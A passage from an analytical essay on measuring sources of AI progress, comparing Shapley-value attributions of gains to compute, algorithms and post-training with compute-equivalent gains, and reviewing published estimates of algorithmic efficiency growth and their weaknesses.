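| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

AlexNet is the 2012 network that began the rapid progress in this field. The share assigned to algorithms falls from 71% to 25% as the starting and finishing models change, so quoting any single row as the history of the field is risky. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, gives rough overall figures of 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

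Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds. For AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 the shares were 70.6% and 29.2%, almost exactly as before, and every share for every pair changed by less than 3 points. (Two rows of the log-odds table add up to 98.6% and 103.1%, which rounding can't explain.) They conclude that their main results do not depend on the choice of scale.

The agreement between the two tables is a weaker check than it looks, because averaging over orders cancels much of the effect of changing the scale. When two causes each add 2 to the log-odds, the share of the one counted first ranges from 32% to 85% in accuracy, depending on the starting point, but the Shapley shares are always 50%. If the causes are unequal, the Shapley shares still depend somewhat on the scale. When one cause adds 1 to the log-odds and another adds 3, the smaller one gets 25% of the credit in log-odds.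 In accuracy, it gets 22% from starting log-odds of −3 and 31% from +1. The agreement therefore shows that the averages are stable, but the shares within each order could still change with the scale.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same method to about 230 language models. They started from the scaling law with a calendar year in each term, tried about 90 versions of it, and chose one mainly by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The chosen version sets the irreducible loss, E, to zero. Its four causes are parameters, training tokens and two kinds of algorithmic progress, one that makes parameters more effective and one that makes tokens more effective. For each pair of models, they calculated each cause's effect on perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss) and averaged it over the 24 possible orders of the four causes.

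They published a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version at NeurIPS later that year. The revised table leaves out parameter efficiency, whose share of the gain was almost always 0%.

| Models compared | Parameters | Tokens | Efficiency of tokens | All algorithmic progress, in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
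| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

The well-known range of 60–95% for compute's share comes from this kind of table, with parameters and tokens counted together as compute. Its ends match the pairs with the smallest and largest shares, which were 59% and 95% in the preprint. The range therefore shows how the share varies across comparisons, though readers could easily mistake it for a margin of error around one estimate. Neither version of the table gives error ranges for the shares.

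The third row covers the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, perhaps the most important architectural change of the period, yet parameters get 83% of the credit. The equation behind the table has no term for architecture, so algorithms get credit for two years of average progress, as they would for any models released two years apart. In a separate fit with a term for the Transformer, Ho and colleagues first estimated in the preprint that the architecture was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, then changed the estimate to 9.6-fold in the revised version.

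Adding up the credits from successive releases can also give a different answer from comparing the first model with the last. Suppose the developer in the invented example had also released the model with new compute and no post-training, which scored 50. Compute would get all 20 points of the gain from 30 to 50, and post-training would get all 20 points of the gain from 50 to 70. Comparing the first and last models directly gives compute 29 points and post-training 11.

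Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In the preprint, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the revised version, the preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and a combination of several equations gives 7.5. The revised abstract still gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to an improvement of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

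Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The second covers language models only up to 2023, before reasoning models, and deliberately excludes post-training. Later studies often estimate faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold in Ho and colleagues' results. The MIRI figure includes post-training, so the two measure slightly different things. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the earlier trend followed compute rather than time, any division that uses the year as a proxy for algorithmic progress is unreliable.

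### Credits read from an equation

The Shapley formula requires a score for every combination of old and new causes. For the step from the 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, that means 16 combinations, but anyone has trained only the all-old and all-new ones. One of the others is a recurrent network with 2012 methods and all of GPT-3's parameters and text. The missing scores are calculated from the fitted equation, so any error in the equation affects the credits, and averaging over orders does not remove it.

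In the preprint, the coefficients for progress in using parameters and in using tokens were 0.004 and 0.036 a year, but both are very uncertain, with 95% intervals that include zero. Fits that make one larger tend to make the other smaller, so their combined effect is more certain than either alone. Yet the table built on these separate estimates gives token efficiency eight times as much credit as parameter efficiency for the step to GPT-3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho recalls that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this result. The revised paper describes its table as illustrative.

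*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raised a more basic objection. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. If developers with better algorithms also use more data or compute, the equation attributes some of the gain from those algorithms to scale.

A made-up example shows how this would affect the shares. Suppose tenfold more data lowers the logarithm of the loss by 0.10. Over several years, developers increase their data a thousandfold, which lowers it by 0.30, and better algorithms lower it by another 0.20. The true share of algorithms is 40%. Suppose also that, within each year, developers with ten times as much data have better algorithms, worth an extra 0.05. An analyst who knows only each developer's amount of data and the year will find that tenfold more data lowers the logarithm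 by 0.15, and will credit the thousandfold increase with 0.45 of the total 0.50. That leaves algorithms with 10% instead of 40%. The effects in this example simply add up, so counting them in another order would not correct the error.

The bias could also go the other way. Whitfill suggests that a company with better algorithms may have less reason to collect data, because it needs less to beat its rivals. If the better algorithms in the example belong to the developers with a tenth of the data, the analyst will credit algorithms with 70%. If better developers use more compute, studies would have underestimated algorithmic progress, but Whitfill's rough estimate of the size of the bias suggests that they have overestimated it.

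That estimate comes from the exponent on data. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed have found an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, the estimated rate may be about nine times too high. Better algorithms make each token worth about 2.5 times as much every year if the exponent is 0.04, but only 10% more if it is 0.37. Whitfill also simulated the bias using the real dataset sizes and dates. When the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

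Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and suspected that most of their models fell in a range of compute where curves with very different exponents look alike. The discrepancy could also arise because their equation has no floor for the loss, which makes the exponent of a curve that levels off seem smaller. They thought this unlikely, since they got similar exponents when they included a floor.

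In the 2026 essay, Ho accepts that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods of estimating it agree. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than its GPT-3, with the same training compute. This evidence supports rapid progress, but most of the methods that agree rely on records of existing models, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost all such methods. Experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithm independently would answer the objection more directly.

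Patel and Han's experiment with old and new recipes and corpora comes close to this. On a logarithmic scale, the Shapley share of data in their joint gain is 72%, the average of its shares in the two orders, 92% and 52%. This figure uses results from trained models instead of estimating the missing combinations with an equation, so developers' unobserved skill can't bias it in the way Whitfill describes.

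### Combinations that nobody would train

Two causes require only four models, but each additional cause doubles the number. Ten causes require 1,024, and a frontier developer can rarely afford even one extra full-sized run. Researchers often estimate Shapley values by sampling some of the orders in which the causes can be added. Yona and colleagues did this for datasets with tens of thousands of examples, and also skipped examples that came too late in an order to change the result much. Their classifiers took little compute to retrain, but a frontier developer would need up to 11 models to follow even one order of ten causes.

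Faster ways to calculate Shapley values do not remove this expense. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that the exact value of a Shapley variant can sometimes be calculated quickly even where the ordinary Shapley value is believed to be intractable. But the paper studies the predictions of a finished model, where researchers can evaluate combinations of inputs without new training. With capability gains, most of the expense comes from producing the scores.

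Some combinations are also so unnatural that their scores mean little. Frye and colleagues describe how explanations of a model trained on census data can involve a husband who has never married. The equivalent in AI development might be reinforcement learning on a network without pretraining. Suppose such a network scores 0 with or without reinforcement learning, pretraining raises the score to 20, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 70. The Shapley value gives reinforcement learning only 25 points, found by averaging the 50 points it adds to a pretrained model with the 0 it adds in a run that no developer would try.

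### Causes that produce other causes

An analyst could instead count only the realistic orders. Frye and colleagues call the result an asymmetric Shapley value. It keeps the first three conditions but drops symmetry, so the analyst can give some orders more weight than others and exclude some entirely. In the last example, only the order with pretraining first is realistic, so reinforcement learning gets 50 points.

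Frye and colleagues designed the method for causes that influence one another. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Age, sex, race and native country can affect education or occupation, but not the other way round, so they allowed only orders in which these four came first. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it also carries information about later circumstances such as marital status and working hours. They also describe the opposite choice, which puts immediate causes first and tends to shift credit to them from root causes. The data do not determine which choice an analyst should make.

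Compute may similarly influence post-training, since a developer with a large base model has more reason to invest in post-training. But putting compute first in the table of invented scores gives it only 20 points, compared with 29 from the ordinary Shapley value. Its credit falls, even though it is treated as the root cause, because the score of 50 comes from a model whose developer increased compute and did nothing else. Frye and colleagues' method instead lets the later features vary with the earlier ones, as they do in the data.

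The equivalent question here is what score developers would reach if they received the new compute and then responded to it. If they would always add post-training, the first step leads to a score of 70, and compute gets all 40 points. If half of them would, the average is 60, and compute gets 30 points and post-training 10. Compute comes first in every case, but its credit can be 20, 30 or 40 points depending on how developers would have behaved, which can't be learned from training runs.

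*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for these calculations, compares asymmetric Shapley values with a related method, causal Shapley values. Both require the user to specify at least a partial causal order. Causal Shapley values also require the user to say where there may be a hidden common cause. In AI development, for example, a company's wealth and skilled engineers may give it both more compute and better post-training, even though neither produced the other. These methods can use knowledge of such relationships, but the analyst has to get that knowledge elsewhere.

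### Reporting the range or the interaction

The Shapley values for compute and post-training are little help in predicting how much more of either would raise the score. In each of the three invented cases below, the score rises from 30 to 70, and compute gets 29 of the 40 points while post-training gets 11.

| | Compute alone | Post-training alone | Interaction | What post-training adds to the new compute |
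|---|---|---|---|---|
| The causes add | 59 | 41 | 0 | 11 points |
| The causes reinforce each other | 50 | 32 | +18 | 20 points |
| The causes are substitutes | 70 | 52 | −22 | 0 points |

A developer who already has the larger base model should pay for post-training in the second case but not in the third. The Shapley values don't distinguish these cases, but the range over orders does, since post-training adds 2 to 20 points in the second case and 0 to 22 in the third. Stating which order produces each end of the range would show the developer how much post-training adds to the larger model.

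Shapley shares from real experiments can be just as uninformative when reported alone. In Mao and colleagues' comparison of two checkpoints, the interaction apparently made up 90% of the joint gain, and the Shapley shares are 45% for pretraining and 55% for reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only those shares might think that either would have achieved about half the gain without the other. Reporting the interaction as well would show that neither achieves much alone.

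The range is also less sensitive to the list of causes. When the analyst divided compute into parameters and tokens, post-training's Shapley value fell from 11 to 8, but its range stayed at 2 to 20. Dividing another cause can widen a range but can't narrow it, because it adds new combinations and keeps all the old ones. However, ranges do not add up to the total gain, and they may be too wide to be useful, as when a cause's share could be anything from 0% to 90%.

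The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a fixed sum, such as a bonus shared between two engineering teams, because the people dividing it need shares that add up and may accept equal treatment as fair. The separate gains and their interaction are more useful for explaining a gain or planning the next model. With two causes, those three numbers and the starting score reproduce all four scores. With four causes there are 11 interactions (six between pairs, four among triples and one among all four), so it is simpler to publish the 16 scores.

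## Expressing each cause as an equivalent amount of compute

A Shapley value divides a gain that has already happened. Forecasters more often want to know how a technique compares with a larger training run. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) makes this comparison possible by expressing the technique's benefit in computing operations instead of benchmark points.

To estimate an improvement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG), researchers plot the scores of models without the improvement against training compute and fit a curve. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the improved model's score. The CEG is that amount divided by the improved model's own training compute.

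Suppose that the new compute in the four invented scores was ten times the old. Without post-training, the tenfold increase raised the score from 30% to 50%, or by 0.85 in log-odds. If the curve is a straight line in log-odds, then

log₁₀(CEG) = (log-odds gained from the improvement) / (log-odds gained from ten times the compute).

On the old model, post-training raises the score from 30% to 32%, a gain of 0.09, so its CEG is about 1.3. On the new model, it raises the score from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.85, so its CEG is 10. This means the new model with post-training would be expected to match a model with 100 times the old compute and no post-training. The developer never trained such a model, so the second CEG depends on extending the line.

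After this conversion, each cause's share still depends on the order in which we count the causes. The two changes together are equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute. On a log scale, the actual increase in compute accounts for 50% of this if we count it first and 94% if we count it second. Measuring the gain in points gives almost the same shares, 50% and 95%.

Expressing each cause as an equivalent amount of compute puts different kinds of improvement in one unit. This let Davidson and colleagues compare a method that looks up similar text, which improves a model's predictions of the next word, with a prompt that makes a model reason step by step, which raises its accuracy in mathematics. The first was worth 8 to 17 times the training compute on one collection of web text, and the second was worth about 9 times on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Methods with equal gains are not necessarily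 equally useful, because each helps with certain tasks while extra training compute helps with most.

### When the gains multiply

If an improvement has the same CEG at every scale, it shifts the whole curve of scores against the logarithm of compute to the left by a fixed distance. Two such shifts add, so the gains multiply:

log(joint gain) = log(first gain) + log(second gain).

This requires the curves with and without each improvement to be parallel. In the invented example they are not, because post-training is worth 1.3 at one scale and 10 at the other.

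The improvements must also not overlap. Suppose a model fails many word problems because it makes arithmetic mistakes. A calculator would prevent these mistakes, and so would writing out each step. If either is worth a tenfold increase in compute, the two together may be worth only ten times the compute instead of 100, because they correct the same mistakes. Pretraining experiments have found similar shortfalls. One measured a joint gain of 7.9 instead of the 21.7 expected from the separate gains, and another measured about 15 instead of 44.

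One of the largest figures in Davidson and colleagues' review, a gain equivalent to increasing model size more than 3,900-fold, comes from multiplying two estimates for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on examples improved people's ratings of its answers more than a 30-fold increase in model size did. Reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the two estimates assumes that fine-tuning would still be equivalent to a 30-fold increase in size for a model 130 times larger. By this calculation, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, is equivalent to an untuned model with about 5 trillion.

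### Gains from post-training techniques

Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organize a model's work into steps), choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of these techniques involve no training. Most of the techniques they studied had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Anson Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI gives the usual range as 5 to 30.

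The same technique could be worth far more on one task than on another:

| Technique | Larger estimate | Smaller estimate | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which can use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | no gain in translation | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
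| Reasoning step by step | over 67 on a letter-joining puzzle | under 9 on several tests | up to 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | about 400 on HotpotQA, a question-answering test | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times on the programming test |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on scientific text | about 1,700 on MATH | about 5 on GSM8K | unchanged |

The last column matters because the CEG leaves out the cost of running a model. For example, the programming system AlphaCode gained more from generating a million candidate solutions instead of a thousand than from a 100-fold increase in training compute. But that gain requires generating a thousand times as many candidates for every problem a user submits.

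Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results rarily included enough models to fit a curve, so they often estimated only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If a small model with a technique beats a large one without it, the technique's CEG must exceed the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much compute, so its CEG was over 20. These bounds depend on which models happen to exist. Google's PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so the largest used about 9 times as much compute as the middle one and 67 times as much as the smallest. Both ratios recur among the estimates.

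The PaLM comparisons probably also overstate the gains from the techniques. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so a model with the same compute but a better balance of size and training text would have been harder to match. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, they found smaller gains. They also warn that researchers may report the benchmarks on which their own techniques do best.

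### Early reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the method to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute, then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored as well as its probable base model, GPT-4o, would be expected to score with about nine times the pretraining compute. Across that test and two sets of mathematics problems, estimates of this multiplier for several models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

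A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends largely on the slope of the fitted curve. *Three challenges facing compute-based AI policies* (Somala, Ho and Krier, Epoch AI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%. This gain of 1.29 in log-odds gives a CEG of 9 if a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.35 to the log-odds, and a CEG of 19 if it adds only 1.0.

Ho and Berg expect their curve to be too steep, because later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, and the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. It therefore understates how much compute it would take to reach a given score by scaling alone, so the method may underestimate what reasoning training added.

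The gain was much smaller on some tests. Reasoning models barely improved at GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, or at a test of creative writing. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while most scores rose by more than 5 points. Ho and Berg suggest that developers find it easier to train for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but they could not reliably predict which tests would benefit.

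Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the longer answers it makes possible. They treated Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. They then divided the CEG with extended thinking by the CEG without it, and found that the training and the longer answers contributed roughly equally. If the total gain were 10, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

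This calculation counts training first. Counting reasoning first would require scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with equally long reasoning. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the half credited to training may come from longer answers.

### Stacking gains in forecasts

Forecasters often convert better methods into an equivalent amount of compute so they can add it to the growth of physical compute. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, then treated expected algorithmic progress as if it were additional compute.

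Including post-training in such a forecast requires a combined gain for many techniques, which researchers have seldom measured. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would be much lower than the product of the separate ones, but found few studies that reported both. The forecaster has to guess, and the guess can matter more than the measurements. Suppose ten techniques each have a CEG of 5 when used alone:

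| Assumption, on a log scale | Combined gain |
|---|---|
| Every technique keeps its full gain | 9.8 million |
| Every technique after the first keeps half its gain | about 7,000 |
| Each technique adds half as much as the one before | about 25 |

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted such a forecast and acknowledged that it involved a lot of guesswork. Besides the problem of combining techniques, they had to assume an "average task", which they considered poorly defined because the gains vary so much. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that better forecasts would need experiments. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* similarly estimates how techniques from 2020 to 2024 "might stack".

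AlphaCode is one of the few systems for which the effects of adding techniques one after another have been measured. Its developers added six techniques to a model with about a billion parameters that generated 1,000 candidate solutions per problem, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The fourth technique added 3.8 percentage points, while the first, third and sixth slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the six together have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 6. Because the results cover only one order, they can't show whether the sixth technique is useless or just adds nothing after the other five.

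### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Capabilities Index. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

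score = σ(s · (θ − d)),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. An early model and a recent one may have no test in common, but the scores of other models on overlapping tests connect them. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year.

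To convert capability into compute, they used the equation

θ = k · ln(C) + b,

where C is training compute, k is the capability gained from more of it, and b represents the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and data, and took the average, 0.168. They then calculated b for other models as the capability that compute did not explain. Among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

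Only three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, had enough data to estimate k, and they disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

If compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the same rise. Dividing each yearly rise in b by 0.55 attributes roughly 55%, 47% or 73% of frontier progress to methods, depending on the model family. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why the slope for LLaMA 3.1 is so low. They were suspicious of it but had no strong reason to exclude it.

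Other ways of analysing the data widen the range further. Estimating k from all models together lowered the rate at the frontier to 2.7× a year. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so the slope included some of the progress in methods. A regression on compute and release date gave 20×. Following models within narrow bands of capability gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

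All these estimates assume that progress raises b and leaves k alone. An appendix to the paper considers what happens if progress raises k instead, so that the line becomes steeper. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well with compute C₀, but k rises from 0.168 to 0.20. Equating the two lines gives

CEG = (C / C₀)^(0.20/0.168 − 1),

where C is the new method's compute. The gain is 1 at C₀, 3.7 at 1,000 times C₀ and 9 at 100,000 times C₀. There is then no single yearly rate, and a forecaster has to say at what scale the rate applies.

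The capability that new methods add without extra compute would also depend on the compute budget. In this example they add 0.22 at 1,000 times C₀ and 0.37 at 100,000 times C₀, whereas a rise in b would add the same amount at every budget. The difference matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve their own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not test for a change in slope because they had too few frontier models with very different amounts of compute.

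The scale also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress at the frontier of the Capabilities Index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. But a scale built mainly from tests like WeirdML could imply a different rate of progress from one built on standard mathematics and programming tests.

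### Results that extra compute can't match

Some improvements have no compute equivalent, because the old method would not reach the new score at any scale. Davidson and colleagues give the example of scaffolds that let a model browse the web, run code and store memories. A model without such a scaffold can't carry out chemical experiments, however large it is, so they did not calculate a CEG for these scaffolds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise treats reinforcement learning and the ability to process images as important changes that are not really gains in efficiency.

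If base models level off at 60% on a benchmark, an improved model that scores 61% has no compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because no amount of extra compute would bring a base model to that score. An improved model that scores 59% may have an enormous CEG. Even a finite CEG can correspond to an impossible training run. Ho and Berg point out that there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than the largest so far.

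A nearly flat curve has the same effect as a limit, because the calculation divides by the curve's slope. The estimate of 400 for LATS on HotpotQA shows how unstable the result can be. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold, and Davidson and colleagues estimated from the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. The CEG is then 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the tenfold increase added 20 points, the CEG would be about 90, and if it added 10, about 8,000.

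Minerva's fine-tuning, combined with a vote among several answers, had an even larger estimated CEG of 1.2 million on MATH, but only 6 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible and blamed the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A very large CEG may therefore mean that a technique is powerful, or only that scaling barely helps on that test.

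### Compute missing from the totals

Calculating a CEG also requires an accurate count of the compute that the improved model used. As with DistilBERT, analysts usually count only the compute used to train a distilled model and leave out the compute used to train its teacher. Somala, Ho and Krier add a third component, the compute used to run the teacher to produce material for the student.

Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT, which had used about ten times as much compute, so Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at about 10. But training GPT-4 alone took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 240 times Orca's total. Including that compute would turn the gain into a large loss. Including all of it might also misstate Orca's gain, since OpenAI did not train GPT-4 to produce Orca's training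 data, and doing the same for every model trained on GPT-4's answers would count the same run many times. No measurement of Orca determines what share of GPT-4's compute to include.

Effective compute is especially misleading for distillation. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, and distillation lets a student model match the resulting model with 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10, but a distilled run of 10²⁵ FLOP would not perform like an ordinary run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because no teacher of that quality exists.

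Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the rate only from about 6× to 5× a year, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Training on text written by other models raises the same problem. Generating such text took about 25% of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, according to Somala, Ho and Krier. Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute do not include the compute used to generate it.

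Developers also rarely publish how much compute they spend on post-training. Suppose reasoning training makes a model as good as one with ten times the pretraining compute. If that training used 10% as much compute as pretraining, the gain per operation is 9.1-fold, but if it used as much as pretraining, the gain is only fivefold. Reasoning training for o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. But Somala, Ho and Krier report that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, much faster than compute for pretraining, so leaving it out causes a larger error for later models.

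### The spread of published rates

Anson Ho's survey collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Including their error ranges, the estimates for pretraining run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. None of them fully captures progress in post-training.

Part of the spread comes from fitting lines to very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. How the lines are averaged also matters. MIRI reached its figure of about 60× by fitting a line at each level of capability and weighting the levels by judgement. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and arrives at about 4×, from only a few data points.

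Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Ho finds 10× hard to believe if it refers to algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies nearly a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs are not very different. Ho suspects that, besides better data, methods whose benefits grow with scale explain much of the gain.

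The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of roughly 2× to 6× a year, citing a single study from 2024. It also estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5× a year. If compute kept growing at that rate, a millionfold increase in effective compute would take six years at the lower end of Ho's range and two and a half years at the upper end.

### Compute equivalents and Shapley values

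Both methods can use the same experiments, but they measure different things. In the invented example, the Shapley value assigns post-training 11 of the 40 points, while the CEG of post-training is 1.3 on the old model and 10 on the new one. An engineer deciding whether to post-train the new model or pay for a larger one needs the CEG of 10 and the cost of each option.

| | Shapley value | Compute-equivalent gain |
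|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much of a past gain should each cause get, if we average over all orders? | How much more compute would match the improvement without using it? |
| Data needed | A score for every combination of old and new causes, or 2ⁿ scores for n causes | A scaling curve without the improvement, a score with it, and the compute behind both |
| Sum of the parts | Always equals the total gain | Logarithms add up only if the curves are parallel and the improvements do not overlap |
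| Dependence on the metric | Shares can change even when we only rescale the score | Rescaling has no effect between measured points, but the assumed shape of the curve matters beyond them, and loss and accuracy can give different gains |
| Dependence on the baseline | Changes with the first and last models and with the list of causes | Changes with the reference algorithm and the amount of compute |
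| Dependence on the benchmark | Each benchmark gives its own shares | Each benchmark gives its own gain, which may be enormous or undefined where scaling barely helps |
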